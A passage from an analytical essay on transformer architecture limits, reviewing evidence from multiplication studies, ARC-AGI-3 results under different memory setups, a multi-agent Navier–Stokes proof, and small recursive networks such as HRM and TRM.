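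Four per cent seems high if it means tasks as demanding as tracking five cups, because very little ordinary text depends on a long series of ordered updates. The figure is more plausible if it includes tasks that a single recurrent layer can do but a transformer needs many layers to express. The theory doesn't cover that case, since it treats each task as either expressible or not.

The theory correctly predicts that the hybrid would have a lower B and about the same exponents, but the other evidence is mixed. Hybrids with Gated DeltaNet scaled better than hybrids with Mamba-2, as they should if expressive power matters. But Gated DeltaNet scaled about equally well with and without negative eigenvalues, even though these eigenvalues made a large difference to state tracking. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory and that something else about Gated DeltaNet,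 such as more stable training, could explain its advantage.

Siems and colleagues found the same with Complex KDA. It extrapolated better than ordinary KDA on state-tracking tasks and ran at 96% to 97% of its speed, but the two did about equally well at language modelling with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. This tie is weak evidence against the theory, because Allen-Zhu found that designs that differ clearly in larger runs often can't be told apart in runs of that size.

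Average loss may also fail to show a benefit, since rare skills barely affect it. A layer that handles long chains of updates perfectly could still help a model follow a long program. Siems and colleagues mention a test closer to such use, in which Shin and colleagues trained models to predict videos of a shell game. The models did better on longer games when their recurrent layers allowed negative eigenvalues. Comparing two large hybrids that differ only in whether they allow negative eigenvalues, on long stretches of real code, would test the theory much better than another comparison of training loss.

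## What the results of current AI systems show about the transformer

Some researchers have predicted limits on transformers by testing real models rather than by proving theorems. A few of those predictions named a particular task and are now old enough to check, and most have proved inaccurate. The implications for the transformer are less clear, because the systems that pass the tests today differ in training, tools and memory, as well as size, from the systems that failed them.

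### Multiplication

The best-known prediction is about arithmetic. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 got only 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problem sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it on worked solutions gave the same pattern, as did a much longer training run that cost $50,000.

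Dziri and colleagues attributed these results to pattern matching. The product 347 × 256 must end in 2, because 7 × 6 is 42, and the first digits of the two numbers are a good guide to the first digit of the answer. A model can therefore get the first and last digits right without doing the whole multiplication. They concluded that writing one token after another is "a fundamental challenge that cannot be resolved" by asking for a step-by-step solution. Elsewhere in the paper they were more careful, and suggested combining transformers with planning or with methods that refine a first answer.

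Constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply, so theory never ruled out transformers doing it. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, showed that the obstacle can be the training. They trained a transformer with two layers and four heads to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. With ordinary training it got less than 1% right, and a 12-layer version did no better. The small network got 100% right when they trained it on examples with the working written out, then removed the working a few tokens at a time until only the question and answer were left.

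The middle digits are the hard ones to compute. In 12 × 34, the units digit needs one product, 2 × 4 = 8. The tens digit needs two, 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so it is 0 with 1 to carry. The hundreds digit is 1 × 3 plus the carry, which gives 408. With four-digit numbers, a middle digit can depend on four products and a carry that depends on all the earlier products. The network with ordinary training never learned the four middle digits of the eight-digit answer. In the successful network, the first layer computed products of pairs of digits and stored them at various positions, and the second layer used attention to retrieve the ones it needed. Bai and colleagues also fixed the failure in a second way, by adding a training target that made the network predict the running sum.

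The same small transformer scores under 1% or 100% depending on how it is trained. The other half of the 2023 finding has held up better. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) reports that standard transformers still fail almost completely on numbers longer than those they trained on, and that adding parameters doesn't help. It attributes this failure to the way the problem is laid out. In long multiplication as children learn it, each step involves only two digits and a carry, so information doesn't have to move far.

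Bai and colleagues point out that recent commercial models that multiply correctly may be using tools, so a right answer from one of them is weak evidence that its network can multiply.

### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 100%

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019 and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. In the first two versions, each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, in which the player must discover the controls and the goal. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs.

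Leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September, which showed that the earlier scores were not a ceiling. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have also risen, from 37.6% a year ago for the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified to 95.8% for GPT-6.2.

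According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's staff had expected that even an AI that could finish the benchmark's games would need many more actions than a person. They had tested about 500 members of the public, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median player on 96% of the levels. On average, it needed about half as many.

ARC Prize doesn't regard this as proof of human-level AI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Companies could also train their models on similar games once they knew the format, and the scores alone can't show how much that helped.

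### The same model with and without its memory

ARC Prize tests models in two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses the provider's software, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The table combines ARC Prize's figures with others that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports from the foundation's December results.

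| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Even the models' ranking depends on the setup. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads in the adapted one.

More surprisingly, GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across levels of reasoning effort in the standard setup, but were at least 96.7% at every level in the adapted setup, even with reasoning effort set to "none". Keeping earlier work raised the model's scores more than reasoning for longer did. It also reduced the cost at the highest effort from about $26,000 to $17,000.

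An earlier dispute was about the same thing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July. The Decoder explains that the test setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how retaining the reasoning and condensing old context tripled the model's scores. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, and ARC Prize answered that a common setup is the only fair way to compare companies. Both have a point, but their setups measure different things.

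The network was the same in both runs, but in the run that produced the 7.8% it lacked access to its own earlier text. That result alone therefore doesn't show that attention can't keep track of a game over hundreds of moves.

Other parts of the system also add to the score. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code, the model wrote a separate set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, these included a route finder, a program for the combat rules and another that predicted the patrols. Even without code, it wrote notes in a compact, algebra-like notation of its own for positions and moves. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbols, calls this extraordinarily vindicating, though he wants to know how robust the ability is. If much of the work happens in written symbols and programs, the score reflects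 the network combined with the notes and programs it writes.

Results from the foundation's own contest support the same conclusion. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards, using an open Qwen model on limited hardware without internet access. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, its agents tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules and dead ends. Frieder credits many complementary choices in design, training and software rather than any single component. The model also uses sparse attention, so the result is not clear evidence for full attention.

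### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Some AI results come from systems much larger than one network. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is an extreme example. The equations had been the subject of a million-dollar prize problem since 2000. The proof shows that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

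OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked at once in the group that found the proof. They could run code, search a stored copy of the internet and send one another messages. Staff gave different groups different versions of the problem, so some tried to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth and others looked for a counterexample. When a team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, staff moved agents from other prize problems and gave them that solution. Staff later used OpenAI's coding tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. Partway through, they switched to a newer version of the model.

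The agents found the proof after 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. Each agent averaged roughly 13 million tokens, about 13 times what fits into a context window of a million. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours turning the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify.

Such a run is hard to reconcile with the theoretical part of *Faith and Fate*, which argued that errors build up exponentially over a long chain of steps. If the proof depended on 10 million of those tokens, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of being a fatal mistake that was never corrected, the chance of avoiding any such mistake would be about 0.005%. The agents must have caught many of their own mistakes. *Faith and Fate* had also recommended adding methods that refine a model's output, and that advice has held up better than its argument about the limits of transformers.

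The proof counts against Sakana AI's doubts about novel situations, but it is poor evidence about what attention can do, because many other factors contributed. Some of the ideas came from people. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already realised that the outside force, a term most experts ignored, might be a way to break the equations. OpenAI began the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems, which was itself useful information. Nobody has published a run with 100 agents, with one agent working 10,000 times as long, or without the internet, so there is no way to tell which factors the proof needed.

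### What is inside the leading models

OpenAI's account describes the agents, prompts and messages in detail but not the layers of the network. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Marcus wrote that as a scientist he found it disappointing to know so little about how the system works. Anthropic and Google don't publish their layer designs either, so the best closed models may not be pure transformers.

If GPT-6.2 turns out to be a hybrid, its perfect score doesn't show what full attention can achieve alone, but if it is an ordinary transformer, critics can't attribute the score to an undisclosed change of design by OpenAI.

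Results from open models show that the type of architecture alone is a poor guide to performance. Kimi K3, in which about three quarters of the layers are recurrent, scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July, according to ARC Prize. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a hybrid from another family, scored 1.9% in October. The two models differ in size, data and training, any of which could explain a gap that wide.

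The same problem affects comparisons over time. In the standard setup, OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. More reinforcement learning, better data, a bigger network or different layers could each have produced the jump, or they may have worked only in combination. If, for example, new training data adds 5 points by itself, longer reasoning adds 5, and the two together add 40, there is no correct way to divide the 40 points between them.

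### Small recursive networks

In June 2025, the Singapore laboratory Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a very small network with 27 million parameters and no pretraining on text. Sapient reported a score of 41% on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark and credited the model's brain-inspired design, which pairs a slow module for planning with a fast one for working out details. An outer loop feeds the result back into the network until a learned signal stops it.

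Unlike an LSTM, HRM takes in the whole grid at once and goes over it repeatedly, as a looped transformer does.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested HRM on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, changing nothing else. Without any tuning, the transformer version scored within about 5 points of HRM, which had used more computation. The outer loop, which repeatedly refines the answer, mattered much more. A single round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of that benefit came from training. A network trained with up to 16 loops scored over 15 points higher than one trained without refinement, even when both got only one pass at test time.

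The other big contribution came from the choice of training data. HRM trains on the worked examples that come with the test puzzles, though not on the answers. When ARC Prize removed all the other puzzles from training, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. While solving a puzzle, HRM is given one grid and an identifier for the puzzle, but not the worked examples. It must already have learned the rule for that identifier, so it can't attempt a new puzzle without more training.

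The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) dropped the two modules in favour of a single network of two layers and did better, with 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2 from 7 million parameters. On these puzzles its two layers use self-attention, so it is no replacement for attention. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined a released version:

| Test of TRM on ARC-AGI-1 | Score |
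|---|---|
| Full procedure, with a vote over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle | 40.0% |
| One attempt at the original puzzle | 29.25% |
| Vote, stopping after the first recursion step | 38.25% |
| Vote, with the wrong puzzle identifier | 0% |

The zero is expected, since the identifier is the network's only clue to which rule applies. The third row is more informative. The network reached nearly all of its accuracy after one step, so it does little extended reasoning on these puzzles at test time.

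Running a network for longer helps more on Sudoku than on some other puzzles. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) raised their network's score on very hard Sudokus from 85.1% to 96.7% by letting it run eight times as long. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that extra steps helped most on arithmetic and Sudoku and much less on mazes and ARC. Its largest and most consistent gains came from making training more stable, and doubling the number of layers didn't reliably help.

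Glass and colleagues' network also reached 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. Its memory works by averaging:

s ← (1 − a) ⊙ s + a ⊙ f(s, x)

where s is the memory, x the puzzle, f the two-layer network and a a set of fixed rates between 0 and 1. This is the update from minGRU with gates that never change. Entries with a rate of 1 keep only the latest result, while those with a rate near 1/49 change slowly, and the network gives its answer from the slow half. Without the averaging, the Sudoku score fell from 91.2% to 55.0% while accuracy on the training puzzles rose to 99.3%. So an old idea from recurrent networks clearly helps here, by preventing the network from memorising its training set.

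But a network doesn't need recursion to get scores like these on ARC. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small, plain transformer that scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2 after an hour and a half of training on one consumer graphics card. Like HRM and TRM, it trains on the test puzzles' examples and learns a separate vector for each puzzle. That shared method explains the scores better than recursion does.

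Small networks are still improving. Faisal reports that one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard this year. That is remarkable for its size but well below GPT-6.2's 95.8%, and because the network was trained only on coloured grids, it can't do other kinds of tasks.

### Where credit and blame belong

Nearly every leading AI system descends from the transformer, but this doesn't show that the transformer is the best design, because it has also had most of the money, the fastest software and the most experienced engineers. To support that claim, several laboratories would have to train rival designs at scales up to near the largest, with equally good software, and with reinforcement learning and tools adapted to each design. They would also need to measure computation and running time on more than one kind of chip. If the transformer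 performed best at every budget and its lead grew, it would be fair to call it the best of the designs tested. The comparisons with LSTMs come closest to such a test, but they were done at a tiny scale.

A current system can fail for reasons other than attention, so a failure alone doesn't show that attention is to blame. Researchers need two experiments on the same failure to find the cause. In one, they replace the attention layers and keep the data, training and tools. In the other, they keep the attention layers and change the rest. Suppose a coding agent completes only 40% of long tasks because it loses track of which files it has changed. If replacing some of its attention layers raises that to 43%, and giving it a log file raises it to 75%, the problem was mostly in the software around the model. If the log file makes no difference and the new layers raise the rate to 75%, attention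 was an obstacle.

Researchers have run the second kind of experiment on multiplication and on ARC-AGI-3, and both times the failure went away even though the model still used attention. They have run the first kind on state tracking, where small hybrids with the right recurrent layers succeeded and a transformer didn't. Nobody has yet published both experiments for a failure that matters to users of a leading model. Closed laboratories could run them most easily because they have the models, the training data and the records of failures.
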